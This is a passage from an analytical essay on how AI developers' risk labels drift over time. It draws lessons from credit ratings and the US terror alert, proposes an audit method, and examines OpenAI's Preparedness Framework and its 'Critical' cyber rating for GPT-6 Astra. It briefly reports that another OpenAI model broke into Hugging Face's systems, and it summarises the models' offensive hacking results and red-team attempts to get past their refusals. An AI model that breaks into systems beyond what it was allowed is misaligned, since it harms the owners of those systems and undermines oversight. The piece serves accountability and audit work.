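If lending to companies had really become riskier, stricter ratings would not be drift. Baghai and colleagues tried to test this with default rates, but default rates vary so much with the economy that the researchers could not draw a firm conclusion. They then looked at what investors charged companies to borrow. Companies whose ratings had been lowered most by the stricter standards paid less than others with the same rating, so investors apparently thought the standards had become too strict. Investors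 only partly corrected for this, and a company that lost a notch to stricter standards still paid most of the extra borrowing cost that normally comes with a one-notch lower rating.

Other researchers doubt that standards tightened across the board. *The myth of tightening credit rating standards* found little sign of tightening after comparing each company with the average company of its time, and traced most of the earlier result to two stock-market measures. *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards* found that from 1985 to 2002, agencies became stricter about investment-grade ratings but more lenient about lower ones, and that from about 2002 they became stricter about both. Enron and WorldCom collapsed around that time, so fear of further embarrassment may have played a part. The evidence for some tightening is fairly good, but the size of the tightening depends heavily on what one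 holds constant.

Research on mortgage-backed securities, by contrast, suggests that the agencies' ratings became inflated over time. The same agencies could apparently be too strict with one product and too generous with another. One likely reason is that a few large banks brought in much of the mortgage business, while no single company's fee mattered much to them.

Competition seems to have pushed company ratings up as well. The third agency, Fitch, issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared industries where Fitch had grown quickly with those where it had not. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had grown quickly, and their ratings predicted default less well. In one estimate, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as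 likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

This is consistent with the evidence of tightening, because Becker and Milbourn compared industries within the same year, which removes any trend common to all of them. Standards could have tightened everywhere but least where Fitch was strongest. The result is somewhat fragile because it depends on how one controls for other differences between industries. Still, they argue plausibly that an agency protects its reputation for the sake of future profits, which rivals reduce. Reputation is also a weak check when defaults are rare and come years after the rating, and the wait for evidence may be even longer for AI catastrophes.

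### A terror alert with two unused colours

The US government's colour-coded terror alert, which had no customers to please, drifted towards alarm. It began in March 2002 with five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). By December 2010, officials had changed the level 16 times but had never set it below yellow, according to Security Magazine. They used red only once, in August 2006, for a plot against flights from Britain, according to the Congressional Research Service. The level for the country as a whole was only ever yellow or orange.

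The Homeland Security Advisory System Task Force concluded in 2009 that the threat level "more easily moves up than comes down", but all five nationwide orange alerts ended within about a month. The aviation level is a better example. It spent three days at red in 2006 and then stayed at orange until the system closed. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records that, at the meeting on the task force's findings, one member complained of a "permanent orange" in the big cities. The chairman replied that most of the country was still at yellow.

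Fear of blame probably explains much of this. An official who lowers the alert a week before an attack may lose their job, while one who leaves it too high for a year risks little. The Task Force recognised that the department found it hard to lower the level, and proposed that any raised alert lapse within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. It also wanted to cut the scale to three levels, with "guarded" as the lowest.

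The security writer Bruce Schneier also criticised the colours for requiring nothing specific of the public. His *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* contrasts them with the US military's DEFCON levels, each of which requires units to take particular actions. Police forces and companies did draw up plans for each colour, and the Task Force thought the system worked reasonably well for them, but it found the public indifferent at best. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the colours with detailed, targeted warnings.

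### What pushes an AI developer's labels down, and what pushes them up

Whether a scale becomes milder or more alarming depends on which mistake hurts the issuer more. An analyst had reason to avoid "sell" because using it wrongly could lose a banking client, and an official had reason to choose a level above "yellow" because a mistaken "yellow" could lead to an inquiry. AI developers face consequences for erring in either direction.

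Pressure to release on schedule pushes labels down. If a severe label delays a model, a rival may win the customers. The protections a severe label requires also cost money, as they did with Astra. Legal exposure gives companies another reason to choose lower labels. If a company writes that its model is highly dangerous and someone later uses the model to cause a disaster, the victims' lawyers can quote the label to show that the company knew of the danger.

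Developers also have reasons to rate risks too high. A severe capability label can help sell a model, since one that can break into well-protected systems can also help their owners find the weak points first. Investors and governments may take the warning as proof that the developer is ahead. Fear of blame also pushes ratings up, as it did for the terror alert, because a "low" rating would look terrible after a catastrophe. Regulators are also more likely to punish a company for hiding a danger than for exaggerating one. The law can push ratings either way, depending on whether a developer worries more about having admitted a risk or about having denied it.

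These pressures differ in timing. Delaying a release costs a company money right away, while blame for a catastrophe may never come. A company that is short of cash or just behind a rival will probably give more weight to the immediate loss.

These pressures also act on different ratings. Advertising rewards a high rating for what the model can do, but not for the risk that remains after safeguards, because few customers want a product that its own maker considers unsafe. Barrow's hypothetical developer, for instance, could impress buyers with a "Critical" capability rating and still release the model as "low" risk. Both ratings may be accurate, but a developer that cared only about its own interests would choose the same combination, so an auditor should look hardest at the safeguards said to lower the risk from "Critical" to "low".

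Attaching duties to a label gives it a practical meaning, which the terror alert's colours lacked for the public. But the duties also make the label more burdensome for the developer to apply, which widens the conflict of interest between the developer and its readers. A developer has little reason to misapply a label that triggers no duties, but readers can easily ignore such a label.

### Predictions that the record can test

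If these incentives matter, ratings of residual risk should stay near the mild end of the scale even as models become much more capable. It would be evidence against this if a developer rated its own model's residual risk as serious and held the model back for that reason.

Capability ratings will probably rise and seldom fall. A rise alone is weak evidence of drift, since capabilities really are rising. A better test is whether a developer lowers a severe label when a model turns out to be weaker than the label suggested, or when its successor does worse on the same tests. A developer that keeps the label anyway is acting like the officials who left the aviation threat level at orange.

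Consequence drift should follow as severe labels become common, because a developer that can't honestly avoid the label "Critical" can still reduce what the label requires it to do. But a developer might keep every requirement in place even after several costly delays, in which case the pressure would be weaker than this argument assumes.

Changes to definitions and pass marks are likely to cluster shortly before a model would cross a threshold, when a severe label would soon burden the developer. Changes made long before any model comes close are more likely to be ordinary maintenance. Near the threshold, developers are also likely to favour wording that falls between two levels, or to apply the stricter safeguards as a precaution without conceding that the model requires them. Either choice gives them some protection against blame while letting them avoid fully admitting that the model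 has reached the higher level.

Finally, labels are likely to loosen most where competition is closest. OpenAI already allows for this in part, because it has reserved the right to relax its safeguards after a rival's release. Comparing labels from one year to the next would confuse the effect of competition with the general rise in capability. To avoid that problem, an auditor could adapt Becker and Milbourn's method, which also avoids it, and compare a developer's cybersecurity and biology labels in the same year, if competition is much closer in one field than in the other.

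## How to test an AI risk label for drift

To test predictions like these, an auditor needs to know what rules a developer had on a given day, what it knew about the model, and which label it chose. Most of this information can come from public documents. The procedure has six steps.

### Steps 1 and 2: collect the rules and list the models

The auditor first collects every version of the framework that defines the label. METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is a good place to start. Older versions are harder to find. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) gathered 43 framework versions from twelve developers and had to get more than a quarter of the files from the Internet Archive.

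An auditor should save a dated copy of every file, even when nothing seems to have changed, because the text can change while the version number stays the same. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced in this way. Most of the differences were trivial, but by late March 2025 Meta had altered version 1.1 of its framework so that it no longer covered models that only match the most capable existing ones.

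Companion documents belong in the collection too, because a promise that disappears from the framework may have moved to one of them. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic removed its commitments on security audits from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and a looser version remains in a separate compliance document. Anthropic has since taken down three earlier versions of that document, so readers can't check its list of changes against them.

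The second step is to make a table with one row per model. Each row gives the date, the label, the framework version in force, the test results the developer cited and what it did next. The label should be in the developer's exact words. In August 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High but wrote only that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. Recording both as plain ratings would lose that difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says several developers made similar announcements in 2025.

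### Step 3: sort the changes by kind

Next, the auditor compares each version with the one before it, clause by clause, and marks changes to wording, tests, pass marks and consequences in separate columns. One revision can tighten a definition and loosen what follows from it, and a single verdict of "stricter" or "looser" would hide that. Zhu's collection has an example of each kind. (xAI makes the Grok models, and red teams are people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.)

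| What changed | Earlier rule | Later rule | What the developer published about the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Google DeepMind: AI progress speeds up substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | September 2025: it speeds up substantially from "historical rates" | It had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Tests | xAI: outside red teams will test the safeguards | August 2025: no such promise | Nothing |
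| Pass mark | xAI: a model must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK | June 2026: a general judgement that the risk is acceptable | Nothing |
| Consequence | Meta: do not release a "high" risk model | April 2026: release it if safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate" | A plain statement of the change |

The auditor should do this comparison before reading the developer's own summary of the changes. When Anthropic updated its policy in April 2026, it published two written summaries and a redline (a copy with every edit marked). Zhu counted five substantive changes, all visible in the redline, but the summaries identified only three.

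### What comparisons of published frameworks have found

Zhu's study is the most detailed comparison so far. It divides each framework into commitments, which are statements that bind the developer to a practice, however loosely. The study tracks 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers, and counts a change as material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firm it is, what the developer will disclose or what happens as a result.

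Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. If the 173 new commitments are included and all count as strengthening, that share falls to 48%. Both figures are fair, because developers added many commitments while weakening many existing ones. An auditor testing a label for drift should care more about the weakening, because it affects words that readers already rely on.

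Zhu also checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the developer's own account. Developers left 30% of material changes out of their accounts entirely. For another 34%, they named the general topic but not what had changed or in which direction. They omitted or only vaguely described 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. They omitted weakenings only slightly more often than strengthenings (33% against 30%), and seem to have described weakenings vaguely more often than they omitted them.

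In the three of Zhu's categories that bear directly on risk labels, developers missed 60% of changes to thresholds, 72% of changes to testing methods and 53% of changes to consequences. The samples are too small to rank the three with confidence, but the results are consistent with the idea that evidence drift is especially hard to see.

One weakness of the coding is that Zhu and several Claude models did all of it, with no second human, and Claude's maker is one of the developers under study. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty commitments, they agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and on its direction. Agreement was lower on whether the developer had announced the change, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The finding that most existing commitments weakened when they changed is therefore more reliable than the exact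 percentages of unannounced change.

Other studies give each framework a score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost marks on several criteria. Scores make companies easy to compare, but they don't reflect changes that fall outside the criteria. The same organisation's 2024 ratings also took system cards and research papers into account, so a company's score could differ between the two editions even if its framework stayed the same.

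The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, 35 of them carried over from the previous edition. The report found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, but some of that fall could come from stricter marking, because the reviewers choose their own weights.

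A fourth method is to check how binding each clause is. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) sorted the practices in one version of OpenAI's policy by whether the policy demands, requests, encourages or allows them. It found that the policy requested evaluation of a small minority of AI risks and demanded evaluation of none. Sorting successive versions the same way would show whether duties had become options.

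### Step 4: back-grade in both directions

Back-grading means grading a new model under the old rules and an old model under the new ones. Suppose Barrow, the hypothetical model that broke into 14 of 20 systems, has a successor called Cobb that breaks into 17. Between the two releases, the developer raised the threshold for "Critical" from 10 systems to 18.

| Model | Under the old mark (10) | Under the new mark (18) |
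|---|---|---|
| Barrow (14 of 20) | Critical (published) | High |
| Cobb (17 of 20) | Critical | High (published) |

The two models get the same label as each other under either pass mark, so the apparent improvement comes entirely from the new mark. Anyone who sees only the published labels will think the newer model is less dangerous. Grading Barrow under the new pass mark also shows how many past warnings the developer would no longer give.

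xAI's draft framework of February 2025 had specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds.

If the tests have also changed, someone has to run the old model on the new test, as OpenAI did when it tried both Sol and Astra on 20 recent software flaws. The conditions must match too, since an older model may look weaker only because it had fewer attempts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have, which makes results hard to compare across models and years. If a rule uses words instead of numbers, at least two people should grade each model separately, without seeing the published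 label, and report how often they disagree.

### Steps 5 and 6: look outside, then ask whether capability grew

An outside measurement helps because the developer did not choose it. It also allows comparisons between companies, whose labels are not interchangeable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers' thresholds differ so much that third parties struggle to compare them or to verify that a model has crossed one.

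In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested Sol and Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest, "elite" challenges. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty grades don't reliably show how hard a challenge is for that model. The gap between the two models is more informative. It supports OpenAI's decision to give Astra the more severe label, but it can't show whether OpenAI drew the line between High and Critical in the right place.

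The last step is to check whether growing capability explains the pattern by itself. This requires evidence beyond the labels. *Are credit ratings time-homogeneous and Markov?* (2014) found signs of a break in Moody's ratings around 2007 but could not determine whether the agency had introduced new criteria or something else had changed.

A better approach is to hold capability fixed, much as Baghai and colleagues compared similar companies in different years. The auditor looks for two models released at different times that score about the same on the same outside test. If the later one has a milder capability label, growth in capability cannot be the reason. Although each flagship model tends to beat the last, a developer's new small model can score about as well as an older large one, so the two can form such a pair.

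### Two measures, and why one is not enough

Entropy measures how evenly a developer uses its labels. If *p* is the share of models with a given label, then

entropy = the sum, over all labels, of *p* × log₂(1/*p*).

The information in a set of labels is measured in bits, and one toss of a fair coin gives one bit. For an illustrative split of 70% Low, 28% High and 2% Critical, the sum is 0.360 + 0.514 + 0.113, or 0.99 bits. A 40/45/15 split carries 1.46 bits. These two splits are close to the splits in stock analysts' ratings in 2000 and 2003. Three labels can carry at most 1.58 bits, when each applies to a third of the models, and they carry zero bits if a developer always uses the same one.

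Mutual information measures how much, on average, seeing a label reduces a reader's uncertainty about the outcome. In this invented example, a developer labels 100 models on both an old scale and a new one, and outside testers later find 20 of the models dangerous.

| Label | Old scale: models | Of which dangerous | New scale: models | Of which dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
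| High | 28 | 14 | 45 | 9 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 | 15 | 7 |
| **Entropy** | 0.99 bits | | 1.46 bits | |
| **Mutual information** | 0.22 bits | | 0.06 bits | |

If 20% of models are dangerous and nothing else is known, the uncertainty about any one model is 0.72 bits. On the old scale, a "Low" label reduces that to 0.32 bits, a "High" label raises it to 1 bit because half of those models are dangerous, and a "Critical" label reduces it to zero. The average, weighted by the number of models with each label, is 0.50 bits, so the old scale reduces uncertainty by 0.22 bits. On the new scale the average is 0.66 bits, a reduction of only 0.06.

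Readers learn about a quarter as much from the new scale as from the old one, even though its labels are more evenly spread and the share of dangerous models still rises with each label, from 10% to 20% to 47%. Analysts' ratings changed similarly after 2002, becoming more balanced but less informative. An auditor who reported only the entropy would have judged both changes to be improvements.

### Where the test goes wrong

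The most common problem will be having too few models. Suppose a developer has rated ten models, four Low, four High and two Critical, and two of the ten prove dangerous. If it had assigned those labels at random, the mutual information would still average 0.20 bits, almost as much as on the informative scale above. A tester can check for this by shuffling the labels many times and counting how often the shuffled labels score at least as high as the developer's. *The art of probability-of-default curve calibration* (2012), which tests methods on Moody's ratings, excludes the years before 1986 because some grades had fewer than ten borrowers. OpenAI first used its "Critical" label in 2026, so by that standard it will be years before enough models have the label for a statistical test.

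Some thresholds are also meant to be crossed only once. If every flagship model after Astra is rightly rated Critical, the entropy of the newest labels will fall to zero without any drift. The auditor can still back-grade the models and check what the label requires of the developer.

Catastrophes are too rare to test risk labels against. Suppose a developer rates 20 models "very low" risk when each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, which few people would call very low. There is still an 82% chance that none of them causes one, in which case the labels will look perfect. Auditors therefore have to test labels against substitute outcomes, such as whether outside testers get past the safeguards, and a label may predict these better than it predicts catastrophes.

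Developers have good reasons to withhold some details, especially about weapons, which leaves gaps in the table. An auditor should mark these gaps "not disclosed" rather than assume that the test stayed the same. If most of the pass marks are not disclosed, the auditor should report that nobody outside the company can test that label for evidence drift.

### Telling a correction from a convenient change

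Honest corrections can look like loosening. A developer may drop a test because it gives false alarms, or delete a number that never had much basis. Stelling and colleagues accept that some weaker wording may reflect learning, but say that outsiders can't easily tell when it does without a list of changes and the reasons for them.

The timing of a change can be a sign of drift. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their scaling policies "once they become inconvenient", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A change just before a release therefore looks suspicious, but releases are now so frequent that many changes will fall near one by chance. If a developer releases a model every 60 days, half of all dates are within 15 days of a release. The change is stronger evidence of drift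 if it altered the label of the model about to be released, which back-grading can show. Developers commonly promise to review their policies periodically, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and a change made at a scheduled review is less suspicious than one made between reviews.

A published reason is another sign, if it identifies the change. Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite in more than 14,000 words, but Zhu found that 58 of the 86 material changes were not fully identifiable from the explanation. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification for material changes, but Zhu found that the share of unidentified changes did not fall afterwards. A good reason can also be checked. For example, if a developer says it replaced a test because models had begun to score 100%, the new test should still rank the older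 models in roughly the same order.

Finally, honest corrections should include strengthenings as well as weakenings, because a developer that is learning will sometimes find that its rules were too lax. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision contained 17 weakenings and 7 strengthenings, while its next revision, in April 2026, contained 6 weakenings and 10 strengthenings. That looks like good-faith adjustment, although the company's account of the April changes fully identified eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings.

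## OpenAI's levels from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI is a good first case for this test because it seems to have published only two versions of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and April 2025, and both use the words "High" and "Critical". In September 2026 it confirmed its first Critical rating, for GPT-6 Astra, and released the model two days later. Whether this counts as drift depends on what "Critical" originally required.

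### December 2023: two scores for every model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four levels of risk: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The levels applied separately to cybersecurity, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to persuasion, and to "model autonomy", which covered a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research. OpenAI called the thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

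OpenAI planned to score each model twice in each area. The score before mitigation would apply to the most dangerous version of the model that OpenAI knew how to make, including copies specially trained for the misuse being tested. For the score after mitigation, staff would run the same tests on the model with its protections in place.

The two main rules used the second score. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored Medium or lower after mitigation, and would develop it further only if it scored High or lower. Barrow, the hypothetical model that breaks into well-protected systems, might score Critical before mitigation. If safeguards lowered the score to High, its developer could keep training Barrow but couldn't release it. If they lowered it to Medium, the developer could do both. If the score stayed at Critical, the developer could only continue work to make Barrow safer.

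If a model scored Critical before mitigation, or OpenAI forecast that it would, OpenAI promised to have enough safeguards ready "by the time we reach that risk level in our capability development". It also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not begin a Critical-level task unless explicitly told to.

OpenAI illustrated the rule with a hypothetical case. Staff forecast that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, once its training finishes. The company stops training the model until safeguards can keep the risk at High or below, and an outside audit confirms this before further training brings the model to Critical.

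Even in 2023, OpenAI could sell a model that it rated Critical before mitigation, if the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI suggested that limiting a release to trusted customers might count as a safeguard. This was easy to miss for anyone who remembered only that OpenAI would not release models above Medium.

### April 2025: one rating and a judgement

The second version of the framework dropped the Low and Medium levels. OpenAI said these levels had played no part in carrying it out. That is fair for the distinction between them, because OpenAI could release a model at either level. But safeguards also had to bring a more dangerous model down to Medium before OpenAI could release it, and the second version dropped that target too.

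In its place, OpenAI now requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It rates the model's capability as High, Critical or neither, and then its Safety Advisory Group judges the safeguards separately. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

OpenAI called its old method of re-running the tests on the protected model "flawed", and there is a good argument for that. A model that has learned to refuse will fail a hacking test and look harmless, even if an attacker could make it pass with a clever prompt. The 2023 version told testers to look for the worst known case, but the score still depended on how hard they looked. The new method of examining each safeguard is more thorough. But the old method produced a second label on the same scale as the first, which readers could have compared across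 models, while the new one only records whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post from the time, made a similar complaint. Its author thought the new version had a more sensible structure and welcomed its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But the author concluded that the framework wasn't much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

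| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Levels** | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| **Cybersecurity: High** | Finds and demonstrates valuable attacks on hardened targets unaided, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets |
| **Cybersecurity: Critical** | Builds working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects" unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | The same, except that the first condition covers "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
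| **Biology and chemistry: High** | Helps an expert create a new threat, or helps people with basic training create one | Helps novices with a basic technical background create known threats, compared with what 2021 tools allowed |
| **Biology and chemistry: Critical** | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone at all create a known one, or does the whole job through lab equipment | The first and last of these |
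| **AI research: High** | Does open-ended, novel work on the company's own AI code that is a real step towards self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| **AI research: Critical** | Does AI research with full autonomy, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing needed | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months |
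| **Condition for release** | Medium or lower after mitigation | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| **Condition for further development** | High or lower after mitigation | At Critical, "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

Some definitions became easier to meet and others harder. In cybersecurity, both levels seem to have become easier to reach, since "many" systems is a lower bar than "all" software, and a "reasonably hardened" target is presumably easier to break into than a hardened one. This drift goes against OpenAI's interest in mild labels, so it isn't inflation. In AI research, Critical became much harder to reach. A single discovery that doubled efficiency could once have been enough, but the new wording requires four weeks to repeatedly yield as much progress as about 20 weeks did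 in 2024. In biology, a model that enabled complete beginners to make a known weapon would have been Critical in 2023, but that alone does not meet the 2025 definition.

Some changes guard against later drift by tying the baseline to a fixed year. High in biology now means useful help compared with the tools available in 2021, and High in AI research uses OpenAI's own researchers in 2024 as the baseline. Without a fixed year, each new model would have to beat tools that keep improving to count as High, so the label would become harder to reach while its wording stayed the same.

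### What left the framework

OpenAI also stopped rating persuasion. In 2023, it had defined Critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In 2025, it argued that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide remedies. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. The definition of severe harm had also become narrower, requiring the death or severe harm of thousands of people where the 2023 version counted "many individuals".

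thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejected the argument. He agreed that persuasion needs a response from society, but thought this did not excuse OpenAI from tracking it. His view is persuasive at least for the Critical level, since a model that could talk almost anyone into anything might do damage on any scale. The removal was not hidden, however. OpenAI explained it in the framework, and Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) put it in the headline.

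Persuasion came back as a subject in May 2026, when OpenAI listed "harmful manipulation" among the risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. But OpenAI has set no levels for this risk and describes its approach as exploratory. The lack of a persuasion rating in a system card therefore doesn't mean that the model is unpersuasive.

The legal framework has its own scale, from Tier 1 to Tier 3. Its top cybersecurity tier uses the same definition as Critical but has no instruction to halt. Whether OpenAI may release a Tier 3 model depends on how much risk remains after safeguards. The framework also covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so "Critical" is still the main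 label to track.

### How a rival could loosen the safeguards

One clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival's release. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's model lacks comparable protection, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and share information to show that it is still more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not cite the clause when it announced Astra.

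Competition can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival has released a similar model with weak safeguards, the group might conclude that OpenAI's release adds little danger. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce that this affected the decision, so an auditor who watches only for public use of the rival clause could miss it.

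### The cybersecurity label in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, probably the coding model GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI later extended that model's safeguards to the general-purpose GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to AI Productivity, a software review site. GPT-5.6 Sol was also High.

OpenAI released Astra four weeks after the first warning. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of new test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical, and announced this the next day. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing the release of one of its own models because of cyber risk.

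On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run and a significant share of the work on Astra were still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

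It is not clear how much of the pause was due to the label. OpenAI named two causes, the possible Critical rating and the break-in at Hugging Face by another of its models. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in. But on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that the two-week pause had followed the break-in and was meant to secure the systems used for training. The break-in seems to have been the main reason for that pause.

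Two measures can be traced more directly to the label. OpenAI halted work on Astra that did not meet the stricter security controls, and it expanded its monitoring of Astra's tool use, which it had previously required only in training and testing.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September. On 22 September it added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and treated both as High. GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical, followed in November. The UK AI Security Institute has since said that its own tests support the rating for both Astra models.

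### The evidence for "Critical"

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on its own tests and on public ones, and the security company Irregular ran further tests. Astra did better on all the tests below, though by very different margins.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in large pieces of browser software | 79.1% | 85.4% |
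| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete a long attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

OpenAI's security experts also had Astra try to break into two widely used products, a browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas or directions. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to try the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

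These results clearly put Astra above Sol, but whether they meet the threshold for Critical is a matter of judgement. The first condition for Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's experts tested two. Irregular found severe flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases with Astra's help, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI gives pass marks for its biology tests in the text of the system card, but not for its cybersecurity tests. It has also retired the two automated tests it used for High in cybersecurity, because models had reached the tests' ceilings. Without a pass mark, an auditor can't check from the scores alone whether the next model gets its label on the same evidence.

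OpenAI could therefore have defended a rating of High, at least for a while. By choosing Critical, it took on a greater burden than the evidence strictly required, which is evidence that it was candid. But a severe capability rating is also good advertising, and in the system card OpenAI introduces Astra as its most capable broadly released model immediately before giving the rating.

Grading Astra under the 2023 wording gives a similar result. The first condition for Critical covered all software in that version, and Astra probably would not have met it, since it failed on 12 of the 22 Sandbox Bench targets and on all seven of Irregular's hardest challenges. Astra might have met the second condition, which has not changed and requires new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. OpenAI did not specify which condition Astra met, though its plain-language summary follows the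 first. If OpenAI relied on the first condition, Astra may be rated Critical only because that condition was reworded in 2025.

The cheaper models help show whether the threshold for High rose. GPT-6 Sol did no better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on three of these tests, and OpenAI labelled both High. GPT-6 Sol scored 66.3% on SEC-Bench Pro, equalled the older model's single success on Sandbox Bench, and reached 22.1% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, compared with the older model's 30.3%. If the threshold had been rising, a later model with similar scores might have received a lower label, though these launches were too close together to reveal a slow change.

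The High rating covers a wide range of capability, however. GPT-6 Luna scored 34.2% on SEC-Bench Pro and failed every challenge in OpenAI's set of recent flaws, yet it has the same rating as both Sols. This is compression, but it gives the weaker model a more severe label than its scores might suggest. Customers have to read the scores to find out which High model is more dangerous.

### Did the top label lose its force?

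The events of August and September can be read in two ways. In the first reading, OpenAI used its most severe label candidly, announced it before it was certain, and accepted delays that milder wording could have avoided. In the second, OpenAI has now applied the label "Critical" to a product that anyone can buy, although the public had understood the word to mark the point where development stops.

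The 2023 limits on release and development both applied after mitigation, so the second reading is wrong if it assumes that Critical capability alone ruled out a release. To grade Astra's release under the 2023 rule, an auditor would have to judge whether its safeguards bring it down to Medium. In 2023, Medium meant a model that made skilled attackers much faster at key tasks, for example by saving more than half their time.

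Astra might well have passed. With ordinary access, it completed 2.4% of requests for code that demonstrates an attack, compared with 92% for vetted security professionals in the Daybreak Blue programme. Known methods of getting past its refusals produced no successful attacks on one of OpenAI's main tests. Four outside companies looked for new methods and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found some, which it then addressed. Vetting might also have counted, since the 2023 version mentioned trusted customers as a possible safeguard. But OpenAI never published a score after mitigation for Astra, so this is an estimate.

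Timing supports the second reading better. The 2023 version required safeguards to be ready by the time a model reached Critical, and its example allowed six months' warning. With Astra, OpenAI had only a few days of test results before it concluded that the model might already be at Critical. It then paused work and strengthened the controls. It had already tightened security because of the break-in, which helped, but it added some of the new safeguards after the model had the capability they were meant to contain, which was too late by the 2023 standard.

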